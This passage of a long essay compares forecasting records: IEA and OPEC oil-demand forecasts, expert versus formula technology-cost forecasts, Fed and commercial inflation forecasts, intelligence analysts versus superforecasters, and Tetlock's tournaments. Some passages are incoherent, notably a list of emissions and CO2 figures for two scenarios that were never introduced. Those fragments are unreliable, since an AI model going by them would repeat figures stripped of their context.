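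The IEA's record is similar. Wachtmeister, Henke and Höök (2018), in *Oil projections in retrospect*, compared its annual outlooks from 2000 to 2016 with the outcomes. Five years ahead, the average error was 4% for world oil supply but 37% for both the oil price and the supply of unconventional oil, most importantly American shale. The forecasts of total supply were more accurate because the agency expected too much oil from OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and too little from shale, and these errors largely cancelled out.

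An error of 4% is less impressive than it sounds, because oil supply changes slowly. In the 2010s demand grew by about 1.4 million barrels a day each year, or roughly 7% over five years, so a forecast of no change would have been off by about that much. Against that baseline the IEA's skill score would be a little over 40%, which is respectable but much lower than the scores of Exxon's climate projections.

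The IEA's solar power forecasts were much worse. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030, a level reached in 2016. In 2025, solar contributed more than any other source to the growth in the world's energy supply, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

Oil price forecasters can sometimes beat a simple rule. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for the US Congress, reviewed its own record and found that its price forecasts for one and five years compared favourably with assuming a constant price after inflation, and with the forecasts of the EIA and the research firm IHS Markit (CBO 2020). But its errors varied nearly three times as much in the fifth year as in the first.

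### OPEC against the International Energy Agency

OPEC and the IEA publish rival forecasts of world oil demand every month, and their forecasts for 2024 were unusually far apart. From July 2023 until August 2024, OPEC expected demand to grow by 2.25 million barrels a day in 2024, according to Arab News' *OPEC slashes global oil demand growth forecast* (2024). *Opec expects robust oil demand growth* (2024) reported that the IEA's forecast in January 2024 was 1.1 million, less than half as much.

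OPEC then lowered its figure five times in a row, to 1.61 million in December, according to Argus Media's *Opec trims oil demand growth forecasts again* (2024). It had also cut its forecast for 2025 from 1.85 million to 1.45 million. The IEA raised its own 2025 forecast from 1.05 million in January of that year to 1.1 million in February, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA increases 2025 global oil demand forecasts* (2025).

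| Growth in world oil demand, million barrels a day | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OPEC's forecast in January of that year | 2.25 | 1.45 |
| IEA's forecast in January of that year | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Later estimate by OPEC | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Later estimate by the IEA | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Nobody directly measures the world's oil use, so OPEC and the IEA have to estimate even past use. OPEC's estimate for 2024 is from January 2025 (investingLive (2025)) and its estimate for 2025 is from December 2025 (Argus Media's *Opec keeps demand outlook unchanged* (2025)). The IEA published both of its estimates in 2026. The two organisations' estimates for these years differ by as much as their forecasts did.

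If the IEA's estimates are right, a forecaster who had simply expected the average growth of the 2010s, 1.4 million barrels a day, would have beaten OPEC in both years:

2024: the simple forecast missed by 0.65, OPEC by 1.50 and the IEA by 0.35
OPEC's skill: 1 − 1.50 ÷ 0.65 = −131%. The IEA's skill: 1 − 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 46%
2025: the simple forecast missed by 0.75, OPEC by 0.80 and the IEA by 0.40
OPEC's skill: 1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.75 = −7%. The IEA's skill: 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.75 = 47%

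Judging both forecasters only by the IEA's estimates of actual growth seems unfair to OPEC. By OPEC's own estimates, the IEA was still closer for 2024, missing by 0.40 against OPEC's 0.75, but OPEC was slightly closer for 2025, missing by 0.15 against 0.25. The IEA's forecast was therefore closer for 2024 by both sets of estimates, while for 2025 each organisation's estimates favour its own forecast. The IEA calls the growth in both years "in line with IEA projections", which is generous, since by its own estimates its January forecasts were too high by 47% for 2024 and 62% for 2025.

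The IEA and OPEC both overestimated growth in oil demand for 2026 because neither had forecast the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which disrupted exports from the Gulf. In February the IEA expected demand to grow by 850,000 barrels a day (IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026)), and on 11 March OPEC expected growth of 1.4 million (OPEC's *Monthly Oil Market Report* (2026)). By November OPEC had cut its forecast to 180,000 barrels a day, according to Leadership's *Nigeria* (2026). The IEA reported that demand had fallen by 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter and 3.8 million in the third, compared with a year earlier (Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026)). If the IEA's figures are roughly right, OPEC's forecast of a small rise over the whole year cannot be right.

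OPEC's long run of cuts suggests a fault in its forecasting, whoever's estimates are right. A forecaster who uses all the available information should be as likely to revise upwards as downwards, because any predictable revision should already be in the forecast. Five revisions in a row in the same direction would happen by chance only about one time in sixteen. The fault is common among oil forecasters. Moghaddam, Dehnavi and Wirl, in *Are published oil price forecasts efficient?*, studied price forecasts by organisations, think tanks and companies, and found that they changed too smoothly to reflect all the available information. Forecasters seemed to start from the current price and add steady growth, much as the planners of the shale projects had. The forecasts were also so alike that averaging them didn't help.

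### Experts and the cost of new technology

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested how well experts predicted the costs of six energy technologies. It compared estimates that researchers had collected from experts between 2007 and 2016 with the forecasts that simple formulas would have produced from the data available at the time, then checked both against actual costs in 2019.

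Under one of the formulas, Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, a $100 product will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. Under another, Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Neither formula uses information about how a solar panel or a battery works.

The formulas did better than the experts. The formulas' ranges, which were meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the institute of one of the researchers, the experts were overconfident and gained no advantage from access to information that wasn't yet public.

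In five of the six cases, both methods underestimated how fast costs would fall. The researchers warn against concluding that formulas always forecast better, because they compared few technologies over ten years at most, and the technologies were related. A policy that made solar power cheaper probably made batteries cheaper too, so the six results are not independent tests.

Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher at Imperial College London, gave a social reason for cautious forecasts in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*. He said that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has done so. If he is right, some experts may have forecast more accurately in private than in public, and their public errors would show a lack of candour rather than a lack of skill.

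Experts do better when asked about what they know. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts rated how complex a technology's parts were and how much each had to be customised for its site. The researchers then used past data to turn these ratings into cost forecasts. In the study's tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs.

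### Why warming is easier to project than the price of oil

Carbon dioxide absorbs heat the same way it did in 1982, so a model that described this correctly then is still correct. No comparable physical law fixes the price of oil. OPEC's crude averaged $67.90 a barrel in February 2026 and $112.12 in October, a rise of 65% (IranOilGas Network's *Global oil market highlights in October 2026 as reported by OPEC* (2026)). To predict that rise, an economist who understood the oil market perfectly in February would also have had to foresee a war.

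Things that change slowly are also easier to forecast. The EIA says it projects energy use better than prices partly because cars, appliances and factory equipment are expensive and last a long time, so demand can't change quickly. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air changes even more slowly, because each year's emissions add less than 1% to it.

Emissions after 20 years: 22% higher, or 81% higher
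Carbon dioxide after 20 years: 373 parts per million, or 380
Added forcing: 0.50 watts per square metre, or 0.60

They differ by almost half in final-year emissions, but by only a fifth in the added forcing that drives the warming. A forecaster can therefore be quite wrong about energy and still predict global temperature closely, as Exxon did. Over a century the difference would be much larger, because the growth rates compound.

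Forecasts of the oil price also affect it when people believe them. If everyone became convinced that oil would cost twice as much next year, producers would hold some back and traders would buy more now, so the price would rise immediately. Expectations of high prices around 1980 affected the price more slowly, by encouraging companies to drill for more oil, which helped to bring prices down.

Expectations about warming can change how much carbon dioxide people emit, but not how the atmosphere responds to it. If governments had believed Exxon's graph in 1982 and cut emissions sharply, the planet would have warmed less than the graph showed.

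## Do institutions with private information forecast better?

Exxon abandoned its Colorado shale project on 2 May 1982. The day before, its managers were better placed than anyone outside the company to predict that decision, but they had no such advantage in predicting the price of oil. Private information may therefore improve only some of an institution's forecasts. To measure its effect, researchers have compared insiders' forecasts of company profits, inflation and political events with those of outsiders who lacked the insiders' data.

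### Company managers and outside analysts

Many publicly traded companies publish forecasts of their annual earnings, and outside financial analysts publish forecasts of the same earnings. Managers see orders, costs and inventory before anyone else does, so one might expect the companies' forecasts to be much more accurate.

*Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' and analysts' forecasts of annual earnings per share and found that managers were not always more accurate. Managers did better when earnings depended on actions they took that outsiders could not easily anticipate, for example when the company had unusually high inventories or spare capacity, or was making a loss. A manager with a warehouse full of unsold goods knows whether the company is about to cut its prices. Analysts did better when a company's earnings moved with the wider economy,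 including GDP and energy costs. When earnings moved with the rest of the industry, the two groups were about equally accurate, although analysts have a reputation as industry specialists.

An oil company's profits depend heavily on the price of oil, so these results suggest that its managers may forecast its earnings no better than outside analysts do.

Facts about the firm and facts about the economy can't always be separated cleanly. *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) found that managers' forecasts became relatively more accurate in downturns, even though downturns are events in the wider economy. The paper suggests that managers can better infer how a downturn will affect their own company's earnings. This is compatible with the earlier result, since an analyst may be better at predicting a recession while a manager knows which customers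 will cancel their orders.

Earnings are also unusual to forecast, because the forecaster can influence them. Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) point out that managers affect analysts' forecasts by giving them guidance, and affect reported earnings through the discretion that accounting rules allow. If managers forecast $2.00 a share and the year is heading for $1.97, they may be able to add the missing three cents, perhaps by lowering their estimate of how many customers won't pay. Their forecast would then look accurate partly because they had adjusted earnings to match it, which Exxon could not do with global temperatures.

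Trueman's *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy of Management and Analyst Earnings Forecasts* discusses why managers' forecasts are often at least as accurate as those analysts publish afterwards, even though the analysts could simply copy the managers' figures. Analysts may distrust the managers, or may not want clients to think they have nothing to add. In either case, they don't make full use of an insider's forecast that is freely available to them.

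### The Federal Reserve and private forecasters

Before each meeting to set interest rates, staff at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), forecast inflation and economic growth in a document called the Green Book. The Fed keeps the Green Book secret for five years, after which researchers can compare it with the forecasts that commercial forecasters were selling or publishing at the time.

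Christina and David Romer did this for forecasts up to 1991. Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, asked whether commercial forecasters could have improved their inflation forecasts by seeing the Fed's. They estimated this relationship:

Actual inflation − commercial forecast = a + b × (Fed forecast − commercial forecast)

Suppose the commercial forecast is 4%, the Fed's is 5%, and a is zero. If b is 0, the best estimate is still 4%, and the Fed's forecast adds nothing. If b is 0.5, the best estimate is 4.5%. If b is 1, the best estimate is 5%, and the commercial forecast is redundant. The Romers compared the Fed with three commercial sources, including a monthly survey of about 50 forecasters. For quarters after the current one, b was typically between 1 and 1.5. Someone with both forecasts should have put essentially no weight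 on the commercial one.

The Romers reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000). Their finding is strong evidence that the Fed had better forecasts, but weaker evidence that it had secret facts. They attributed the advantage to the Fed's large forecasting staff, who could have produced better forecasts by working harder on the same public statistics.

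*Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2008) extended the comparison to 2001. (The Great Moderation is the period, beginning in the 1980s, when American growth and inflation became much steadier.) The paper also compared both sets of forecasts with two simple baselines, average inflation over the previous four quarters and average growth to date. The table converts its results into skill scores based on squared errors.

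| Forecast | Fed, 1974–1991 | Commercial, 1974–1991 | Fed, 1992–2001 | Commercial, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 56% | 50% | 38% | 15% |
| Inflation, a year ahead | 62% | 38% | 24% | −18% |
| Growth, current quarter | 62% | 59% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth, a year ahead | 20% | 11% | −29% | −6% |

D'Agostino and Whelan conclude that after 1991 the Fed was more accurate only for inflation, and only over a very short horizon. They estimated how much weight a forecaster who had both the Fed's prediction and a private one should give the Fed's. For inflation a year ahead, the weight fell from 1.57 in the earlier period to 0.28 in the later one, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

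The table is more favorable to the Fed. A year ahead, the Fed's squared errors on inflation were about 39% smaller than the commercial forecasters' before 1992 and about 36% smaller afterwards, so by that measure its lead hardly changed. The table and the test of weights can both be right if the commercial forecasters of the 1990s were consistently too high or too low by a similar amount, because the test corrects for a constant error before measuring what the Fed's forecast adds. Ten years of data may also be too little to reveal a modest advantage. On growth a year ahead, the Fed did worse than the commercial forecasters and significantly worse than the baseline.

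If the Fed's lead did shrink, its growing openness may explain why. D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that Fed staff once had inside knowledge of where interest rates were heading and how much inflation the Fed would tolerate. On this account, the staff had the kind of advantage managers have from knowing their own plans, and lost it as the Fed began explaining its policies to the public in the 1990s. The Fed's remaining lead on current inflation seems to come more from diligence. Its staff track details such as changes in state sales taxes and incentives for buying cars, which anyone could follow with enough patience.

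Inflation had also become less persistent. A simple model in the paper assumes that each quarter's inflation keeps a fixed fraction of the previous quarter's departure from the average. The fraction fell from 0.84 in the earlier period to 0.32 in the later one. Suppose that an insider knows the current quarter's inflation exactly and an outsider knows only the long-run average. The share of the outsider's expected squared error that the insider avoids is the fraction raised to twice the number of quarters ahead:

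One quarter ahead: 0.84² = 71% before 1992, and 0.32² = 10% afterwards
Four quarters ahead: 0.84⁸ = 25% before 1992, and 0.32⁸ = 0.01% afterwards

Commercial forecasters knew much more than the long-run average, so the Fed's real advantage would have been smaller than these figures suggest. But the figures show how the same private information can be valuable in one decade and almost worthless in the next, even if nobody leaks it.

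The public could not read the Green Book, but it could see the Fed's interest rate changes. When the Fed raised its target rate by one percentage point, its inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about a quarter of a point above commercial forecasts. The Romers found that commercial forecasters then raised their inflation forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 points, apparently because they took the rate increase as a sign that the Fed knew something they didn't.

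In 2023, the economists Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson offered a different explanation, that the Fed and private forecasters may both be reacting to the same public news. After a strong jobs report, for example, the Fed may raise rates and forecasters may raise their inflation forecasts without any information passing between them. If Bauer and Swanson are right, anyone who treats the Fed's decision as evidence of private information is counting the jobs report twice.

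### The claim that amateurs beat the spies

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters in a government project, drawn from universities and elsewhere, had beaten the average intelligence analyst by roughly 30%, even though the analysts had access to intercepted messages and other secret material. People often cite this claim as proof that superforecasters, the generalists with the best records in forecasting tournaments, outdo professionals who have classified information.

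IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams competed to forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. The intelligence services also sponsored the development of two forecasting platforms between 2010 and 2020, one of which was an internal prediction market, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022). In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability.

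In 2015, Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed the tournament, and his colleagues compared the two groups on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. On a version of the Brier score, which measures error, the intelligence market scored 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15. The volunteers' score was 34.7% lower, calculated before rounding.

Both the forecasters and the way of combining their forecasts differed between the groups. Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, explains that the volunteers' winning score came from a formula that gave more weight to people with good past records and then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. That last step can help because averages are often too cautious. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 70%:

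Average of the two forecasts: 70%
Odds from both pieces of evidence together: (0.7 ÷ 0.3)² = 5.4 to 1, or 84%

The analysts' market had no such correction, and it gave the most weight to the most confident traders. Arb, a research consultancy, reports that when the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written by two members of Arb for the think tank IFP, puts the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

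The market format alone probably doesn't explain why the analysts lost. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, by Atanasov and colleagues, compared prediction markets with polls of forecasters who worked in teams, using data from a large tournament that lasted several years. The two formats were statistically tied, but small groups of elite forecasters beat large groups of ordinary ones under both. The volunteers' formula may therefore have won mostly because it gave more weight to people who had already done well. The intelligence services could have weighted their analysts in the same way, but nobody knows how accurate the result would have been.

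Goldstein and colleagues also did not test a group made up only of superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, have confirmed that the volunteers' pool mixed superforecasters with regular forecasters. They add that a market of superforecasters alone, which ran the following year, was statistically no more accurate than the formula. This gives some indirect support to the popular claim, but it compares superforecasters with the formula, not with the analysts.

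Ignatius's figure may rest on other data, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes an account in which the project beat the intelligence market by 25 or 30%, about the same margin by which superforecasters were beating the project's own market. If that account is right, analysts with classified information were forecasting roughly as well as ordinary volunteers using newspapers and search engines.

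This result is weak evidence that the secret material was of little use, because the test was poorly suited to measuring the value of secrets. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, commented on Arb's review that nobody knows whether the analysts were answering questions in their own fields. An expert on politics in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble as a break from work. The questions also had to be ones the public could sensibly answer, which probably excluded many of the subjects spies know most about.

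Even inside an intelligence agency, a report's readers can miss what its writers know. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that the intelligence market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. The reports rarely state probabilities, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the reports' scores depended on who read them. Analysts who were better forecasters themselves also produced better scores for the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. So we can't tell how much of the error came from the people who wrote the reports and how much from the analysts who interpreted them. A policymaker with clearance to read everything could still come away with the wrong probability if a report said only that something "might" happen.

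### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Better evidence about analysts' accuracy comes from Canada, where managers in one intelligence unit had analysts attach numbers to their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The forecasts pointed the right way 94% of the time. Their Brier score was 0.074, and a forecaster who always stated the overall share of predicted events that happened would have scored 0.240:

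Analysts' skill: 1 − 0.074 ÷ 0.240 = 69%

The analysts were slightly underconfident, so events they called likely happened more often than they predicted. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly, but counting these as partly right or wrong raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

This is an impressive record for world politics, though 69% may overstate the analysts' skill. The baseline ignores the differences between questions, and most countries don't start a war in any given six months, so someone who always predicted no change might have scored well too. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes later examined 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013, and found no evidence that easy topics explained the good results. But no outsiders answered the same questions, so we can't tell from the Canadian record how much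 of the analysts' skill came from secret material. Senior analysts did better than junior ones, presumably with much the same clearance, which suggests that experience explains part of their skill.

Officials do much worse when they answer alone and without preparation. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials of NATO countries and their partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. These were survey answers, whereas the Canadian analysts specialised in their region, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager. The contrast suggests that an institution's procedures can matter more than its members' confidence. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.

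### The warning before the invasion of Ukraine

The best recent example of forecasts based on secret information beating public ones is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. From early December 2021, US intelligence called the risk of an invasion notable, and later very high. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February, according to IFP. On 18 February they gave a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv.

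American and British agencies issued blunt public assessments and even released details of suspected Russian efforts to manufacture a pretext (Rovner 2022, *Intelligence and War*). The outside forecasters therefore had the warnings but gave them too little weight. This was reasonable, since they could not inspect the evidence and governments sometimes exaggerate threats. An agency with a long record of candor would have persuaded them more easily.

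One case can't show that intelligence agencies usually forecast better than the public, especially a case people remember because the agencies were right. It does show that they are well placed to predict decisions that require visible preparations. Whether Russia would invade Ukraine depended largely on a few people in Moscow, who had to move troops and give orders that spies could observe. The agencies couldn't look in anyone's files to learn how well the Ukrainians would fight.

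### When private information helps

A manager who knows that a factory will close, or a spy who knows that an army has its orders, can predict the outcome almost directly from that fact. But the oil price in 2035 depends on decisions that people have not yet made, and nobody can have inside information about most of them. An oil company may learn before anyone else that a well is dry, which should help it predict next year's production from the field but is almost no help in predicting world demand in 2050.

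Private information can be less useful for longer-range forecasts because facts go out of date. An invasion plan is a better guide to next month than to next year, since the planners can change their minds. But some private facts stay informative for decades. If a manufacturer's unpublished tests show that a chemical causes cancer in people, the finding will still apply in thirty years because human biology won't have changed. The company could then predict an increase in cancer better than any outsider, even if it forecast its own sales badly. Exxon might have had a similar advantage in predicting climate change if its knowledge of carbon dioxide had been private, but most of it was published in journals.

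To forecast better, insiders also have to use their information honestly, with themselves as well as with others. Oil companies have the best data on their own Norwegian fields and still make biased production forecasts. The Romers studied forecasts that Fed staff wrote for colleagues who needed them to be accurate. Their results are weak evidence about forecasts that an institution issues to reassure the public, because the people who write those may have different reasons for choosing a number.

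### Why secrets seem more accurate than they are

People tend to overrate information because it is secret, which psychologists call the secrecy heuristic. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy demonstrating this. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, they judged documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council to be of higher quality if the documents were secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions if those were based on secret information.

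This is an understandable rule of thumb, because governments do keep some information secret for its value, but they also keep much of it secret because it is embarrassing or out of routine. During the 2013 debate over the National Security Agency's collection of phone records, the researchers warned in The New York Times that people overvalue information simply because it is secret. If intelligence analysts do this too, they may give an intercepted remark more weight than a better-informed newspaper article.

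The confidentiality of Exxon's 1982 climate briefing similarly makes its accurate graph seem more remarkable than it is, since the warming estimate behind the graph came from published science. A company could also exploit the appeal of secrecy by telling the public that its forecast rests on data it can't share, a claim that is easy to make and that outsiders can't check.

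## Do subject experts forecast better than skilled generalists?

Domain experts, who have professional knowledge of a subject, usually forecast it better than the general public, but they have rarely shown a clear lead over generalists with a good forecasting record. Researchers have tested this by asking experts and other people the same questions and scoring the answers. The results matter because a company with no secret data may still be believed on the grounds that it employs scientists. That argument depends on professional climatologists or economists forecasting their own subjects better than an outsider who reads the news.

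### How a forecasting tournament works

The organisers write questions about whether events will happen by a set date, and name in advance the source that will settle each answer. Each question must be precise enough to score, such as "Will either country recall its ambassador before 1 June?" rather than "Will relations worsen?" Participants give a probability for each possible answer and can change it as news arrives, often for weeks or months. Once the answer is known, the organisers calculate each participant's Brier score.

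A raw Brier score would reward people for choosing easy questions, so organisers compare each forecaster with others who answered the same question. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a tournament that did this daily. Participants gained points each day their latest forecast was more accurate than the median participant's and lost points when it was less accurate. This rewards diligence as well as insight, because an expert who forecasts once in January and never updates is compared in March with people who have read two more months of news.

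Organisers also combine the forecasts, and averaging alone improves them. Suppose one person gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens:

Errors of the two forecasts: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, an average of 0.13
Error of their average forecast, 70%: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and the more the forecasters disagree, the larger the improvement. In the disease tournament, the median participant was no more accurate than someone who gave every possible answer the same chance. Yet the simple average of everyone's forecasts beat all but six participants, and nobody beat the organisers' best formula, which gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. A pool of generalists will therefore often beat a single expert, even one who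 knows more about the subject, so a fair test has to pool the forecasts of both groups or of neither.

### Experts, dilettantes and simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran his first forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s and published the results in the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about twenty years he collected predictions from 284 experts working in politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He asked them about topics inside and outside their own fields.

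Most questions had three possible outcomes, and the experts rated each from 0 to 10. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a government will lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election. Reports of the study's size range from 30,000 predictions to more than 82,000, probably because some writers count each question once and others count all three ratings.

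The experts Philip Tetlock studied did only slightly better than random guessing, according to the economist John Kay, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that events the experts were 90% confident would happen did so about 70% of the time.

Experts in the study forecast far better than undergraduates who had read a one-page summary of each issue. Collins says in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that commentators rarely mention this result, and people often retell the study as proof that experts know nothing. The experts had little advantage over "dilettantes", who knew about as much as a diligent newspaper reader. These dilettantes were largely experts answering questions outside their own fields, so they were not typical amateurs. Knowledge improved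 the forecasts up to the level of a well-informed outsider, but years of further specialisation added little.

How the experts thought mattered more than what they had studied. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. A hedgehog might explain every crisis in terms of free markets. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes came close to the accuracy of the trend rules, while hedgehogs did considerably worse than random guessing. Foxes forecast better in their own fields than outside them, but hedgehogs forecast worse in theirs, perhaps because knowing more helped them find evidence for a favourite theory.

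Tetlock found that more famous experts tended to make worse forecasts. His explanation is that television producers would rather book an expert who is sure a coup is coming than one who thinks the status quo will probably continue. An institution that chooses its spokesman for confidence may likewise be choosing one of its worse forecasters.

The book did not compare experts with the best generalists, because nobody had yet identified any.

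### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

Tetlock looked for skilled forecasters in a tournament that the US intelligence services sponsored from 2011 to 2015. His team, the Good Judgment Project, was one of five, and it won by a wide margin every year. After the first year, it picked out the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams.

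Luck can't explain the superforecasters' accuracy, because it lasted. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate for two more years, over hundreds of questions on many topics. Lucky guessers would have fallen back toward the average. If a thousand people each guess ten coin flips, the best twenty will look gifted, but they will get only about five of the next ten right. Talent may not explain all of the superforecasters' accuracy either, since they also had better working conditions. The elite teams shared news and questioned one another more than other groups did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

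The project also made ordinary volunteers more accurate. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that training in probability and work in teams both helped. The training taught people to average several estimates where they had them, and to start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases whose frequency serves as a first estimate, or base rate. Suppose the question is whether a president will leave office within a year, and that 10 of 100 presidents in similar positions did so. A forecaster who uses base rates starts at 10%. Then a minister resigns, which the forecaster thinks is twice as likely if the president is on the way out:

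Odds before the news: 10 ÷ 90 = 0.111
Odds after the news: 0.111 × 2 = 0.222, or a probability of 18%

Someone who began with the resignation, and a story about a collapsing government, might easily have said 60%.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that more accurate forecasters changed their estimates more often and spent longer on each question. They also scored higher on tests of reasoning and open-mindedness and knew more about world politics. Superforecasters are generalists in that they make forecasts on subjects they have no professional training in, but they are well informed about many of those subjects.

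*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI language model to look for sixty patterns of reasoning in 55,463 explanations that volunteers wrote for their forecasts. About 77% of the explanations gave causes, while only 19% used statistics or past frequencies. Extreme confidence and selective use of evidence were associated with worse forecasts. The patterns identified weak forecasters better than the very best ones, and the most reliable sign that someone would forecast well was having done so the year before.

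Human readers rated longer explanations more highly, although a forecast's accuracy was almost unrelated to the length of its explanation. They would probably have given an oil company's two-hundred-page energy outlook a high rating too. Outsiders can use an institution's published reasoning to spot a bad forecast, but they shouldn't treat thorough reasoning as evidence of a good one.

The project's best-known comparison with professionals compared its volunteers with intelligence analysts who had classified information. It can't separate the effect of the volunteers' skill from the effect of the better method used to pool their forecasts.

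### When an expert is also a practised forecaster

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the consultancy Arb, searched for studies comparing experts with skilled forecasters and found surprisingly few. According to their review, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally in the best study. In other studies, the experts had aims besides accuracy, or there were too few of them to combine their forecasts well. Yagudin helps lead a forecasting firm, so he had an interest in finding that forecasters do better. The two wrote for IFP that the evidence had reduced their confidence in the forecasters' advantage, which is more credible because it went against that interest.

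The disease tournament that Sell and colleagues describe is probably the most useful test. From January 2019 to March 2020, 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many American states would have high levels of flu. About 69% of the volunteers were health professionals. Another 132 people, a few of them also health professionals, had already proved themselves as forecasters on the prediction market of Hypermind, the company that ran the platform. The published counts make it possible to work out who reached the top ten:

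| Background | People | In the top ten | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professional and proven forecaster | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Proven forecaster only | 121 | 3 | 2.5% |
| Health professional only | about 377 | 5 | 1.3% |
| Neither | about 53 | 0 | 0% |

The winner was both a public health professional and a proven forecaster. Health professionals made up about 70% of the participants and 70% of the top ten, so professional knowledge alone gave no visible advantage. Proven forecasters made up less than a quarter of the participants but half of the top ten. However, the table's first row contains only two successes, and people who answered more questions had more chances to gain points, so the results partly reflect how many questions people answered.

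An unpublished extension of the study had similar results. Experienced forecasters were about 3% better than the average of the experts, and experts with forecasting experience were the most accurate of all. IFP describes this as a test on 217 forecasting problems, which seems to be the number of possible answers to the 61 questions. The 3% lead is small, and the experts had volunteered for a forecasting contest, so they were probably better at forecasting than their colleagues.

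Leech and Yagudin suspect that becoming a top forecaster isn't very hard for an expert, who may need only basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly, though they gave this a 33% chance of being true. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment commented on their review that combining experts and skilled generalists gives the best results. His company sells forecasts, but it would presumably benefit more if customers believed they didn't need experts.

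Someone looking for advice may still do better with a generalist, even if the best expert forecasts better than any generalist. Leech and Yagudin point out that forecasters have public scores, while experts are known by their degrees and publications. An advice-seeker can therefore find one of the best forecasters, but can only pick an expert more or less at random. Institutions could remove this disadvantage by scoring their own experts' forecasts and publishing the results.

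### Whether academic standing helps

If forecasting skill came with knowledge, the most distinguished experts should be the best forecasters. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested this in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They ran an experiment in which people did a simple task under fifteen schemes of pay and psychological encouragement, and asked academics and nonexperts to predict how much work people would do under each.

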